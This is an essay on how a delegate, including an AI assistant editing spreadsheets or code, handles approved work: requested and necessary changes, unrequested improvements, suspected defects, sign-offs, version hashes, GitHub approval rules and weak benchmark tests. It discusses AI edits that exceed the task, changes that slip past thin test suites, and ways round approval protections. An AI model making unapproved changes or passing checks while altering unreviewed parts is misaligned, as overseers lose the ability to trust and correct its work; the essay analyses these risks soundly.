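# Preserving approved work and making unrequested improvements when a task is delegated

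## Approved work and the urge to improve it

Much delegated work involves continuing or changing part of something that has already been approved, such as a report, a program or a set of accounts. The colleague, contractor or AI system doing the job reads the rest and often sees things that could be better. Some are matters of taste, and others are mistakes that the approver missed. Changing them without asking can spoil work that was fine, but keeping quiet can leave a mistake in use for years. The problem is older than computers, but it comes up more often now that AI systems edit people's files directly.

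Suppose a company reports its profits in dollars and does part of its business in Europe. Its finance team has a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's European profit. The spreadsheet subtracts €25 million of costs from €40 million of sales and converts the difference at $1.08 to the euro, which gives $16.2 million. Last month the finance director reviewed the spreadsheet, approved it and dated the cover sheet, and the board is using the forecast to plan. The euro has since risen, and an analyst on the team asks an AI assistant to update the exchange rate to 1.12.

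The assistant finds the rate in a cell on the assumptions sheet. It also notices that a short lookup table could replace the seven nested conditions in the shipping cost formula, and that the model's assumed customer loss is 2% a year, although another sheet in the workbook shows losses of about 5% in each of the last three years.

Assistants of this sort are already in ordinary use. Anthropic describes a version of its assistant Claude that edits workbooks directly, highlights every cell it updates and adds comments explaining the changes. *Claude in Excel*, Anthropic's help page for the product, says users should still review those changes and check that the output matches their organization's own methods. Highlighting makes edits easy to see afterwards, but which edits the assistant should make depends on the kind of change.

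### Four kinds of change

The *requested change* is the new rate, 1.12 in place of 1.08, in the cell that holds it.

Now suppose someone typed 1.08 straight into the formula for European costs instead of pointing the formula at the assumptions sheet. *Welcome to the Excel Community*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the principle that a formula should never contain anything that might need to change. If the assistant edits only the cell on the assumptions sheet, the model will convert sales at the new rate and costs at the old one, and forecast profit will jump to $17.8 million instead of the correct $16.8 million. Changing the second 1.08 is therefore a *change the request makes necessary*: the analyst did not mention it, but the job is not done without it.

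The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with the same gap between what someone asked for and what the job takes. Open Casebook, an online law text, gives the example of a person who asks someone else to repair a car's brakes. The request covers using a half-inch socket and deciding which way to turn it, but clearly not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the parts falls somewhere in between. Changes to a spreadsheet can also fall in between. If the company's contract with its main European supplier fixes the rate at 1.08 for the year, the typed number is deliberate and the "necessary" change would introduce a mistake.

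Replacing the shipping formula would be an *unrequested improvement*, a change that the assistant believes makes the work better but that the task neither asks for nor requires. ICAEW also recommends keeping formulae as short and simple as practicable, which supports the change, but the new exchange rate works just as well with the old formula. Necessary changes and unrequested improvements can occur in the same cell. In the cost formula, changing the typed 1.08 to 1.12 is necessary, while replacing the typed number with a reference to the assumptions sheet is a small, sensible improvement that the task doesn't require.

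The 2% figure is a different case. Nobody asked the assistant to change it, but if the assistant is right, the forecast is wrong today. With losses of 5%, sales would be about $1.4 million lower, and profit would be nearer $15.4 million than $16.8 million. Changing the figure would be the *correction of a suspected defect*. The defect is only suspected because the assistant can't tell from the cell why the figure is 2%. The finance director may know of new long-term contracts that will keep customers from leaving, or the figure may be left over from an old version that nobody looked at again.

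### Who decides, and what a pass means

Agency law also provides terms for the people involved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a statement of American law on the subject, describes agency as arising when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The agent gains power to affect the principal's legal relations with third parties, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). "Agent" has a separate meaning in computing, so *delegate* is a clearer word for whoever does the work, whether a person or an AI system. The *principal* is the person or body that the delegate does the work for and that can approve it. In the example, the company is the principal, and the director and the analyst both speak for it, though not with equal authority. The analyst can ask for a new exchange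 rate, but the assistant cannot tell from the workbook whether the analyst can also approve a new figure for customer losses.

The director's approval is a *sign-off*, a recorded decision by someone with authority that a particular version of a piece of work is acceptable. It is harder than it looks to establish how much of the model that decision covered. The approved version then serves as the *baseline* against which people identify and judge later changes. Engineers use the term strictly. The definitions in *baseline configuration*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, describe a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time and can change only through change control procedures.

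People can also trust work that nobody has approved if it has passed a *checker*, an automatic procedure that tests whether work meets stated criteria. For example, the finance team's workbook might have a cell that turns red whenever the regional totals don't add up to the company total. A *verified result* is work that has passed a checker or that a person has examined and accepted.

A sign-off differs in kind from a checker's pass, not just in strength. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* helps to show how by separating utterances that deliver a finding from utterances that give a decision. A finding, such as a valuation or a diagnosis, rests on evidence and can be sound or unsound. A decision, such as an appointment or a veto, settles "that something is to be so", and its force comes from the authority of whoever makes it. Austin noted that approving can be an exercise of authority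 or a mere reaction. The director's sign-off on the forecast is a decision, while a colleague who glances at it and says "nice work" has only reacted.

An approval can take effect with very little scrutiny. In January 2012 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, received an email asking him to raise a limit on the whole bank's trading risk from $125 million to $140 million. Dimon answered "I approve", and the limit went up. According to the U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), an investigation of a trading loss, Dimon said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, on the recommendation of the risk staff.

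A checker's pass shows that the work met certain criteria when the check ran, but the checker has no authority to approve the work. Editing checked work makes that evidence out of date, though running the checker again can restore it. If the principal has signed off on the work, an edit also replaces the principal's choice with the delegate's, and another pass can't restore what the principal decided. If the assistant replaces 2% with 5%, the regional totals will still add up and the cell will stay green, but the forecast will no longer be the one the director approved.

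Approval is poor evidence about anything the approver never examined. If a director chose 2% on purpose, the assistant has to respect that decision, but if the director never opened the sheet, the number was approved without any judgement about it. Human reviewers often check for mistakes and then decide whether to approve, but the record usually shows only the decision.

### The same situation in software

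Programmers face this problem daily and have built tools to manage it. A *coding agent* is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands to check the results, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. It can edit dozens of files in a few minutes.

A *diff* is a list of the differences between two versions of a file or project. If the assistant made only the requested and necessary changes for the exchange-rate request, the diff would show two edits, one to the cell on the assumptions sheet and one to the number typed into the cost formula. If the assistant also rebuilt the shipping costs, the diff would include a deleted formula, a new table and a row of new references, and the analyst would have to find among them the two edits that mattered.

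*Pull requests*, part of the documentation for the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, defines a *pull request* as a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The proposal gathers the description, discussion, history of changes and automated test results in one place, where reviewers can read the diff and comment before anything enters the shared version. The tests usually come from a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on known inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. The suite is a checker, and a reviewer with authority gives a sign-off by approving the pull request.

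Ordinary spreadsheets often lack this machinery. ICAEW pointed out in *Twenty principles for good spreadsheet practice* (2018) that even a relatively simple change to a badly structured spreadsheet can have unexpected consequences.

### Two ways to go wrong

One error is to alter approved work that was sound. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, wanted to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for programming mistakes. The warnings concerned code in OpenSSL, an encryption library that Debian took from another project. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) traces the trouble to two nearly identical lines in the library's random number generator. One line was dispensable, and OpenSSL's developers had already provided a way to switch it off. The other looked just as dispensable, but it fed the generator its unpredictable data.

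The maintainer knew that he did not understand the code, so he asked on the developers' mailing list, got two encouraging replies, and removed the line. After that, the only input that varied was a number the operating system assigns to each running program. Debian machines could therefore produce only 32,767 different security keys of a given type and size, and strangers ended up with the same keys.

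The fault lasted for almost two years. Each stream of numbers looked random alone, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have exposed the problem. He thought an OpenSSL developer would probably have caught it if shown the diff in a proper review. The replies on the list are also ambiguous. One developer favoured removal "if it helps with debugging", and after a reader objected, Cox conceded that this might have meant a temporary change.

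Almost all the harm fell on users of Debian and of systems built from it, rather than on the people who had the conversation. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reported that the fault was also present in Ubuntu, one of those systems. In the finance example, a broken shipping formula would harm the director, whose name is on the cover sheet, and the board, which would plan with the wrong number. Even a flawless simplification takes some of the team's time, because somebody has to check the new formula.

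The opposite error is to preserve a defect because the work was approved or has a good record. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence in June 1996. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, including a function that kept working for a while after lift-off. On the older rockets, this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and crews had used it once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) presumes they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4 unless a change proved necessary.

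Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than its predecessor, so a value in the unneeded function grew too large for the software to convert, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit was running the same code and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. Nobody had tested the units against the new rocket's trajectory. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until someone shows it to be correct, and rejected the opposite presumption. Furniss, a reporter for *Flight International*, wrote that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million and that the next flight would be delayed well into 1997.

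Leaving working software alone is not safe as a general rule, and neither is removing whatever looks useless. The Ariane engineers presumably followed the first rule, but following the second would have saved the rocket. At Debian, removing what looked useless did the damage, and users would have been safe if the working software had been left alone.

A delegate also tends to be blamed less for preserving a defect than for botching an improvement. If the assistant leaves the 2% alone and says nothing, the company hires and spends against profits that may not arrive. When the shortfall comes, the edit history shows no error by the assistant, and everyone involved can use the sign-off as an excuse. A delegate that cares mainly about avoiding blame will therefore tend to stay silent, even where silence does the principal more harm.

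JPMorgan's trading loss involved a workbook with both kinds of problem. Early in 2012, one of the bank's units wanted a new model for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day of ordinary trading. U.S. Senate investigators found that the bank's reviewers approved the model on January 30 even though they knew staff ran it by hand on spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone". The approval came with a plan to automate the work, but nobody carried it out or checked on it. A known weakness therefore stayed in place under a valid approval, as much from neglect as from deference. Staff also changed formulas and code often, with too few controls, and the model contained a component the reviewers had never approved.

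Calculation errors lowered the reported risk. When the new model took effect, it produced a figure of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one, and no one at the bank challenged the drop. The portfolio's net size roughly tripled by the end of March, and the bank eventually lost more than $6 billion. The investigators attributed only part of this to the spreadsheet. They also faulted the bank for keeping the old risk limit after the new model had halved the figure the limit applied to.

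## Finding out what was approved, and in which version

Before the assistant decides what to do about the 2% customer loss, it has to find out what the finance director approved. The date on the cover sheet doesn't settle that. The director may have reviewed a copy attached to an email, and someone may have corrected the shared copy the next morning without touching the cover. A delegate can usually work out the position by answering five questions, mostly from records it can already open:

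1. Who approved the work? The delegate needs a named person and some sign that the decision was theirs to make. The "last modified by" field on a file only shows who saved it.
2. Which version did they approve? The date of the approval and the file's version history will often identify the exact copy to use as the baseline.
3. What did they check it against? A director who asked whether the forecast was fit for the board has approved more than one who asked whether the layout followed company style.
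4. Did they attach conditions? "Approved once the freight costs are in" is not yet an approval if the freight costs are still missing. A condition can also go unmet after the approval, as at JPMorgan.
5. What has changed since? The delegate compares the current file with the baseline, and also looks at whether the facts behind the work have moved.

Often one or two of the answers will be missing. The delegate can still do the requested job, but it should report which ones are missing and avoid describing the whole file as approved.

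### Signatures moved to a different text

A mistake about which version people approved can be expensive. In late 2003 Mercury Tax Group, a consultancy in Leeds, ran a tax avoidance scheme for about 23 clients. The British tax authority, HMRC, suspected fraud, estimated the lost tax at more than £6 million, and obtained warrants to search Mercury's offices. Mercury challenged the warrants in the High Court. In *Mercury Tax Group Ltd & Anor, R (on the application of)*, the judge, Underhill (2008), explained the scheme using one client's papers.

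The client paid £1 million for a gilt strip, which is the right to a single future payment on government stock. He gave an option to buy the strip for £10,000 to a trust set up for his own benefit. The option made the strip almost worthless to anyone else, and he sold it for £5,000. He could set the paper loss of £995,000 against his tax, although he had really lost very little because the trust sold its option for £984,695. Both sides agreed that this was lawful at the time, as long as the transactions were genuine and happened in the right order.

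Each client had to sign three documents, which set up the trust, granted the option and sold the strip. In early or mid-November the clients signed incomplete drafts. When the final versions were ready, Mercury detached the signature pages from the drafts and stapled them to the new documents.

Some of the differences were blanks that Mercury had filled in, such as the names of the trustee company and the buyer. Others were in passages with no blank to show that something would change. The drafts described stock maturing in 2003, but the final versions described different stock maturing in June 2004, apparently because the planners had realised they might not finish before the first stock matured. The sum going into the trust rose from £2,510 to £3,000, and the trust deed went from 43 clauses to 35.

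The judgment does not settle whether the clients consented. On 25 November the lending bank sent the client a letter describing the loan as money to buy the June 2004 stock, and he signed and returned it. The letter did not point out that the stock had changed, or that the documents he had already signed would need altering. Underhill was "not sure" that this amounted to consent, since some clients may have noticed the change and understood what it meant, and others may not. Commentators disagree about consent, and the judgment supports neither account. Wilson writes that the signing party approved the transfer to the amended version, while according to vLex's *Re-Attaching Executed Signature Pages* nobody notified the signatories of the changes.

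Underhill found HMRC's warrants unlawful because HMRC had led the judge who issued them to believe that Mercury did not tell the clients about the new stock, and had not shown him these letters. Mercury therefore won the case, even though it lost the argument about its signature pages.

Underhill first considered that argument for contracts in general. He thought that when a document's form shows that the parties treat signature as essential, they commonly understand that the document exists "as a discrete physical entity" when they sign it. Signing an actual, authoritative version gives them some protection against fraud or mistake. The parties had also intended all three documents to be deeds, which are a type of formal document. The statute on deeds requires an individual to sign "it" in front of a witness who attests the signature, and Underhill read this to mean that the signature and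 attestation must be part of the same physical document as the deed.

Mercury's lawyers also argued that the change of stock was immaterial. Underhill accepted that the clients probably did not care which stock Mercury used. But these documents existed only to create legal obligations, and someone who takes on obligations about one thing has not agreed to equivalent obligations about another.

### When an altered document still binds

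Mercury had relied on *Koenigsblatt v Sweet*, a 1923 Court of Appeal decision which held that a change made to a contract after signature stands if the signer authorized it beforehand or ratified it (accepted it afterwards). Underhill replied that in *Koenigsblatt* the altered document was the one the party had signed, whereas Mercury had moved a page from one document to another. Mercury's lawyers saw no real difference between writing an agreed change on the original and typing up a clean copy, which was a reasonable argument for ordinary contracts.

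Two English solicitors' bodies, the Law Society and the City of London Law Society, treat *Mercury* as limited to its own facts in their *Note on execution of documents at a virtual signing or closing* (2010). They give *Koenigsblatt* priority wherever the two cases conflict. Underhill's remarks about signatures did not bind later courts anyway, because the court set aside the warrants for another reason.

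The note nevertheless recommends cautious routines for signing by email. For a deed, each signer receives the final document, prints and signs the signature page, and returns both in a single email. For an ordinary contract, the signer can return the page alone, with authority to attach it to the final version. The lawyers can also collect signature pages during negotiations, but they must then send round the finished text and confirm that each signer agrees to it and to the use of the page. The Law Society's *Execution of documents by virtual means* (2010) advises keeping clear evidence of that authority, such as an exchange of emails. Under all of these routines somebody with authority accepts the final text, so even the more lenient view does not support attaching an old signature to a text that the signer never accepted.

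Courts have since been strict about deeds. Taylor Wessing's *Mercury rises over virtual completions* (2020) describes *Bioconstruct v Winspear*, in which someone attached a company's signature page from an early draft to a materially different final version. The judge held the deed invalid despite finding that everyone had intended it to be made this way. Estates Gazette's *Guarantees not executed as deeds were enforceable as contracts instead* reports that guarantees can still bind as ordinary contracts when the formalities for a deed are missing.

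Good intentions don't make an unauthorized change to a deed valid either. Peters & Peters' *Professional titles are not material, but titles to land certainly are* (2026) summarizes *Boult v Together Personal Finance*, in which a borrower agreed to put up her house as security for a loan. After she signed, the lender's solicitor added the title number of a field she also owned, mistakenly believing she had agreed to include it. According to Falcon Chambers' *Top 3 Cases of April 2026* (2026), she had refused to sign an earlier version that covered both properties. The Law Gazette reported that the first judge called the addition an innocent mistake. On appeal, the High Court applied a rule from 1614 against deliberate, material alterations and held that the whole charge was void, so the lender lost its security even over the house, which the borrower had agreed to.

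An edited spreadsheet can mislead people in the same way as Mercury's stapled pages, although no court will declare a sales forecast void. If the assistant updates the exchange rate but not the cover sheet, the director's name and last month's date will appear on a forecast the director has not seen. The assistant can avoid this by telling the analyst that the sign-off refers to the earlier version.

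### Tying an approval to exact content

Programmers can identify a version more precisely than with a description like "last month's forecast". A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single character in the file produces, for practical purposes, a different hash. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, identifies each saved state of a project, called a *commit*, by a hash computed from the project's files, the previous commit's identifier, and details such as the author and date. An approval that includes a commit identifier therefore refers to one exact state of the whole project.

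The finance team could do something similar by putting the approved workbook's hash in the approval email. (Writing it inside the workbook would change the hash.) If the hash still matches a year later, the file is the one the director approved. If it doesn't, the delegate has to compare the two versions, because just saving the workbook again can change the hash by updating details such as the time of the last save. A matching hash doesn't show whether the director read the file, or whether prices have changed in a separate price list that the workbook uses.

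GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the site records the diff as it stood when a reviewer approved the pull request. If the project's administrators have turned on an optional setting, a later change to that diff cancels the approval, and nobody can merge the work into the protected branch until someone approves it again. Without that setting, the approval can remain even if the pull request now includes code the reviewer never saw, so a delegate should check which commit the reviewer reviewed.

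GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes how contributors could previously get around even protected approvals. They could merge an approved change with the shared version on their own computer, add unreviewed changes, and upload the result. On branches with the relevant protections, GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub generates itself. It also no longer counts an approval of one pull request towards another.

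The argument for making approvals lapse automatically when code changes is mainly about security. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that without this rule a developer can push code that differs from what the reviewer approved. The new code might contain an ordinary bug, or an attacker might add something dangerous just before the merge.

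When a change to a pull request cancels its approval, reviewers have to repeat work. For example, a reviewer may approve a pull request and suggest a clearer variable name, and the approval disappears when the author takes the suggestion. Approvals can also lapse when nobody has touched the pull request, because GitHub also considers changes to the shared version that the pull request builds on. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge the first, and lose the approvals on all the others. Reviewers who must keep approving the same work may well stop reading it, which would defeat the purpose of asking them to approve it again.

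GitHub offers a compromise in which older approvals survive, but someone other than the last person to push changes must approve the latest push. One drawback, which Houwing points out in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*, is that a reviewer who applies a few suggestions to the code can no longer approve and merge it alone. For projects worried about people adding unapproved content to approved work, GitHub still considers it safer to have all approvals lapse when new changes are pushed.

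Another approach is to cancel approvals only when the proposed change itself is different. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, compares the old and new diffs and keeps the approval if they match. This avoids much unnecessary re-approval, but an identical change can behave differently once the code around it has changed, as the Ariane 4 software did in a new rocket. Tests can catch some of these problems if they run on the combined result. GitHub's "strict" mode requires contributors to bring their work up to date with the shared version before merging, while its "loose" mode accepts tests that passed on older code.

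### What a checker's pass covers

A delegate also needs to know what a passing check tested. GitHub treats a check required before merging as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so a change can meet the requirement without the test having run. When the tests do run, a pass shows only that the software gave the expected results in the situations tested.

In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) measured how much such tests can leave out. They audited two benchmarks (sets of standard problems) that measure how well AI systems edit existing code on instruction. One, EDIT-Bench, takes its 108 core problems from programmers' daily work. The problems have a median of 4 tests each, and 14 have only one. The tests run a median of only 40% of the statements in the file.

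Some unwanted changes would therefore go undetected. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could measure test coverage for 91 EDIT-Bench problems, and in 39 of them the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. Of the test suites with low coverage, 59% would not detect changes outside the part the AI system was asked to edit. One problem involves adding dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so an AI system could add them correctly and still pass if it also changed the sizes of the network's filters.

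These figures come from benchmarks, and a company's own test suite may be much better or worse. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also used an AI model to help judge what the tests covered. Most of the low coverage was deliberate, for example because a test inspected the code's text instead of running it. Such a test can confirm that the requested edit is there, but not that everything else stayed the same.

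The other benchmark, CanItEdit, has better test suites, with a median of 13 tests per problem and median coverage of 100% of the whole file. Its makers also confirmed that each suite fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code. But full coverage only means that every line ran, and a test can run a line without checking what it produced.

A failed test can also mislead. All 40 AI models evaluated on EDIT-Bench failed the same 15 problems, and the audit traced 11 of those to faults in the benchmark. One test used 5 as the sum of 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7, so seven models that gave the correct answer were marked wrong. A delegate that changed correct code to pass that test would introduce a defect.

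Proof checkers leave a narrower gap. A program such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a pass is very strong evidence that the proof establishes the formal statement. Lean gives only a warning for unfinished steps marked "sorry", so a proof can be incomplete even when Lean reports no errors. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

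Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version states that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the mathematician forgets the words "larger than *n*", a single pair, such as 3 and 5, is enough to prove the statement. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the proof wouldn't establish that there are infinitely many pairs.

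A delegate that tidies a checked proof can run the checker again and rely on the result, provided it has not changed the theorem's statement or the definitions it depends on. Editing a definition can turn the theorem into a different one while the file still passes, so somebody then has to compare the new statement with the original claim.

### Reading doubtful signs

An approval does not expire with age, but the facts behind it may have changed. The director's rate of 1.08 was reasonable last month and is out of date now. The 2% customer loss is harder to explain this way. If the version history shows that the sheet with the 5% losses was already in the workbook when the director approved it, a later change can't explain the mismatch. The director either had a reason for using 2% or missed the problem, and the age of the approval does not show which.

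It is safest to read a partial approval narrowly. In *Bioconstruct*, the lender also tried to enforce a personal guarantee against a man who had initialled some pages and signed on behalf of a company, but had left his own signature block empty. Taylor Wessing reports that the court refused to treat those marks as his personal signature. If the director initialled three sheets of the workbook, the assistant should assume that only those three are approved. Large software projects often divide approval in advance, and GitHub lets them require a sign-off from the designated owner of each part of the code that a pull request affects.

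Silence is even weaker evidence of approval. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, accepts that a party may ratify an altered contract by failing to object within a reasonable time, but only if the party knows all the facts. That fits Underhill's doubts about the bank's letters, which mentioned the new stock without identifying it as a change. It is also a good reason for the common requirement in construction that contractors point out their revisions when they resubmit a drawing. If the assistant tells the director plainly that it has changed customer losses from 2% to 5%, and the director reads the message and does not reply, the silence is slight evidence of consent. It is no evidence if the change appears as the fourteenth item in a list of edited cells.

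A GitHub pull request may show no outstanding objections because someone dismissed one. When a reviewer who has asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the project can dismiss that review. The delegate should therefore read the discussion as well as the current status.

Finally, the person who approved the work may have lacked the authority to do so. The Law Gazette reported a property case in which a husband signed a contract for his wife. The court found that he had no authority to sign and that her later conduct did not ratify the contract. People at work often approve things without authority, usually in good faith. A delegate or colleague has only as much authority as the principal has given them, but their opinion is still useful evidence about the quality of the work. If the analyst agrees that 5% looks right, the assistant has a better reason to discuss the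 figure with the director, but it does not have a new sign-off.

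## How much licence a delegate has

Once the assistant knows which version of the forecast the finance director approved, it must work out what it may change. A delegate's *licence* is the range of changes it may make without asking again. This is usually wider than the literal request but much narrower than the range of changes that would be useful. The analyst's message mentions only the exchange rate, for example, but the 1.08 typed into the cost formula has to change too.

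### Trust with limits

Nobody can look after everything they care about, so people leave some of it to others. The philosophical essay *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) treats trust as letting someone else take care of a particular thing, with some discretion over how to do it. The discretion covers only that thing. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it has acted "in an untrustworthy way, however great his good will".

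Even if the parents turn out to love purple, the babysitter is at fault, because they left him in charge of the child, not the walls. Similarly, Baier says that a friend who listens to someone's troubles can choose how to respond and, to some extent, whom to tell, but that taking steps to remove the cause of the worry without asking could be "interfering impertinence". In *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's work, the philosopher Adrian Piper gives the example of a secretary who has a manuscript to retype and also edits it for style.

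The assistant that rebuilds the shipping formula is in the secretary's position. The analyst put it in charge of the exchange rate and, by implication, of making the model apply the rate correctly. That includes fixing the typed 1.08 but not rebuilding the shipping formula, however much neater the new table would be.

Baier wanted delegates to use judgment when following instructions. A reader for the journal had objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that the mailbox might be sealed, as mailboxes in Washington were on Inauguration Day, and that the parent then trusts the child to do something sensible. The sensible thing is to bring the letter home and let the parent decide what to do next, rather than leave it on the ledge or go too far looking for another box.

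Discretion can go further, as it did with village postmen Baier had known, who read the postcards they delivered. Because they knew people's plans, they could take the mail to a new address without instructions. They could also have used what they read for blackmail. Baier concedes that the more discretion a delegate has, the harder it is to say when the delegate has let the truster down. Her account therefore gives the least guidance about the delegates people rely on most.

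It also assumes that normal people can pick up the cues to where their responsibility ends. A new member of the finance team would learn within weeks whether the director minds other people tidying formulas. An assistant with only one message and a workbook may have almost no such cues. It can partly compensate by following another of Baier's requirements, that delegates must not mislead people about how they used their discretion. If the assistant decides that the typed 1.08 was an oversight, it should tell the analyst so, in case the supplier's contract fixes that rate.

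### Decisions that close a question

Baier's argument explains why good intentions don't extend a licence, but it helps less with the 2% customer loss, where the assistant thinks an approved figure is wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a reason to leave such a figure alone. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he argued that people who make a decision reach a conclusion, stop deliberating, and treat the decision as a reason not to start again. Raz called this an *exclusionary reason*, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones. A soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van may agree with a friend that the order is unwise, yet still think that it rules out acting on that opinion.

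Raz developed the point in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with the case of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator is supposed to weigh the reasons that apply to them, and the ruling then replaces those reasons. If either party could weigh the reasons again, there would have been little point in going to arbitration.

Suppose the director looked at three years of 5% losses, considered the new long-term contracts and chose 2%. An assistant that then "corrects" the figure because of the 5% losses is using evidence the director has already taken into account. The board, the sales team and whoever plans the hiring also need to work from the same forecast, so a stable figure may serve them better than a slightly more accurate one that keeps changing.

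Raz did not think every decision binds in this way. People should normally accept an authority only if they will do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement, or if it solves a problem of coordination. The parties can disregard the arbitrator's ruling if the arbitrator was drunk or took a bribe, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. The common failure in delegated work is that the approver never had the information. If the director didn't open the sheet with the 5% losses, the director can't have taken them into account, so the decision gives the assistant much less reason to set them aside.

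Raz also distinguished an authority's *clear* mistakes from its *great* ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The answer may be off by very little, but anyone can see that it is wrong. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. Raz thought that an authority could bind people despite its great mistakes and yet not bind them where a mistake is clear, because they can spot a clear mistake without repeating the work they left to the authority.

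The 2% figure may be a serious mistake, since it could add $1.4 million to the profit forecast, but it is not a clear one. To be sure it is wrong, the assistant would have to judge again, as the director did, which customers will stay. If the cell contained 200%, the assistant could be certain that something had gone wrong, although it still might not know what the director meant to type.

An exclusionary reason in Raz's sense restricts which reasons people act on. It doesn't stop them from thinking about the question or telling the authority what they think. The assistant can therefore accept the director's figure for now and still ask about it.

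### Reasons nobody wrote down

Even if the assistant cannot find a decision behind the 2%, there may be a reason for it. G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence or gate across a road, sees no use for it and proposes to remove it. A wiser reformer won't allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for. People now call this rule *Chesterton's fence*. Somebody went to the trouble of building the fence and presumably thought it would do some good, so a person who sees no use in it has probably missed something.

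Chesterton's rule is less conservative than it sounds. A reformer who finds out the fence's purpose may conclude that it was a bad one, or that the fence no longer serves it, and can then pull the fence down. In the two disasters described earlier, the rule would have forbidden Debian's maintainer to remove the line from OpenSSL, because he knew that he did not understand it. It would have allowed the Ariane engineers to remove the function they kept, because its purpose was known and Ariane 5 did not need it.

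Anthropic asks its models to make a similar allowance for instructions that come without reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the example of an airline whose customer service assistant is told not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, and would comply even though the order appears to withhold useful information. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give businesses the same benefit of the doubt, even when it can't think of the reason itself, but less of it as the potential for harm rises.

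The weak point in Chesterton's argument is the assumption that somebody built the fence on purpose. Many things in a workbook were never deliberately chosen. Someone copies last year's file, a default value stays in it, and three years later that value looks like a policy. The typed 1.08 may be there only because someone was in a hurry. If later workers preserve every such accident, each one looks more deliberate every time it survives a review.

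The explanation that Chesterton's rule requires may also no longer exist. If the person who built the model has left and kept no notes, the assistant may never learn why the figure is 2%, and searching can't prove that there was no reason. Taken literally, the rule would then never allow the change. The director can still choose a new figure on current evidence, because the director has the authority to accept the risk that the old one had a forgotten purpose. A delegate doesn't have that authority, and so should report that the explanation is missing.

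### The case for initiative

A good delegate sometimes has to do more than the instruction says, though these arguments can seem to favour changing as little as possible. Trade unions have long used the *work-to-rule*, in which employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing else, to put pressure on employers. It works because organizations constantly depend on people using their judgement. An assistant that changed only the cell the analyst mentioned would have followed the instruction exactly but left the forecast a million dollars too high.

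Baier also saw refusing to use one's discretion as a failure of trust. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper's account of Baier's later work includes a husband who never forgets his wife's birthday because his bank has a standing order to send flowers. He is reliable, but he has set things up so that he never has to think about what she might like. Piper also describes a university administration that gives every department the same benefits because finding out which ones deserve them would be too much work.

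A second argument is based on the principal's ultimate goal. The analyst wants a new exchange rate because the board needs a sound forecast, and the board needs the forecast so that the company doesn't hire people it can't afford to pay. None of them would keep a wrong customer-loss figure for the sake of procedure. The assistant may also be better informed than the people it works for. It can read every sheet in the workbook in seconds, while the director may have opened three. If the assistant is probably right, the correction is easy to make, and the director would be grateful, holding back can look like putting its own record ahead of the company's interests.

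Asking questions also takes up the time of the person who delegated the task. A director could spend as long answering twenty questions about a change of exchange rate as making the change alone.

Professionals have a further reason to take initiative, because they owe something to their craft and to the public as well as to the client. An engineer who sees that a beam is too small can't excuse a collapse by saying that the client asked only about the windows. If an engineer's judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, the code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires the engineer to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority.

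That is a strong duty to tell people, but the code does not direct engineers to alter the drawings quietly and send them to the builder. An engineer can also refuse to work on an unsafe design. Refusing is drastic, but the client knows about it and can respond, whereas a client who isn't told about a correction still believes the approved design is being built.

The argument from deeper aims mostly supports the same conclusion. It gives the assistant an excellent reason to make sure the director hears about the 5% losses, but a reason to change the figure only if the assistant has understood the aims and the facts correctly. The quickest way to find out is usually to ask. The director may know about the contracts, or the board may have asked for an optimistic case to see how much the company could spend if everything went well.

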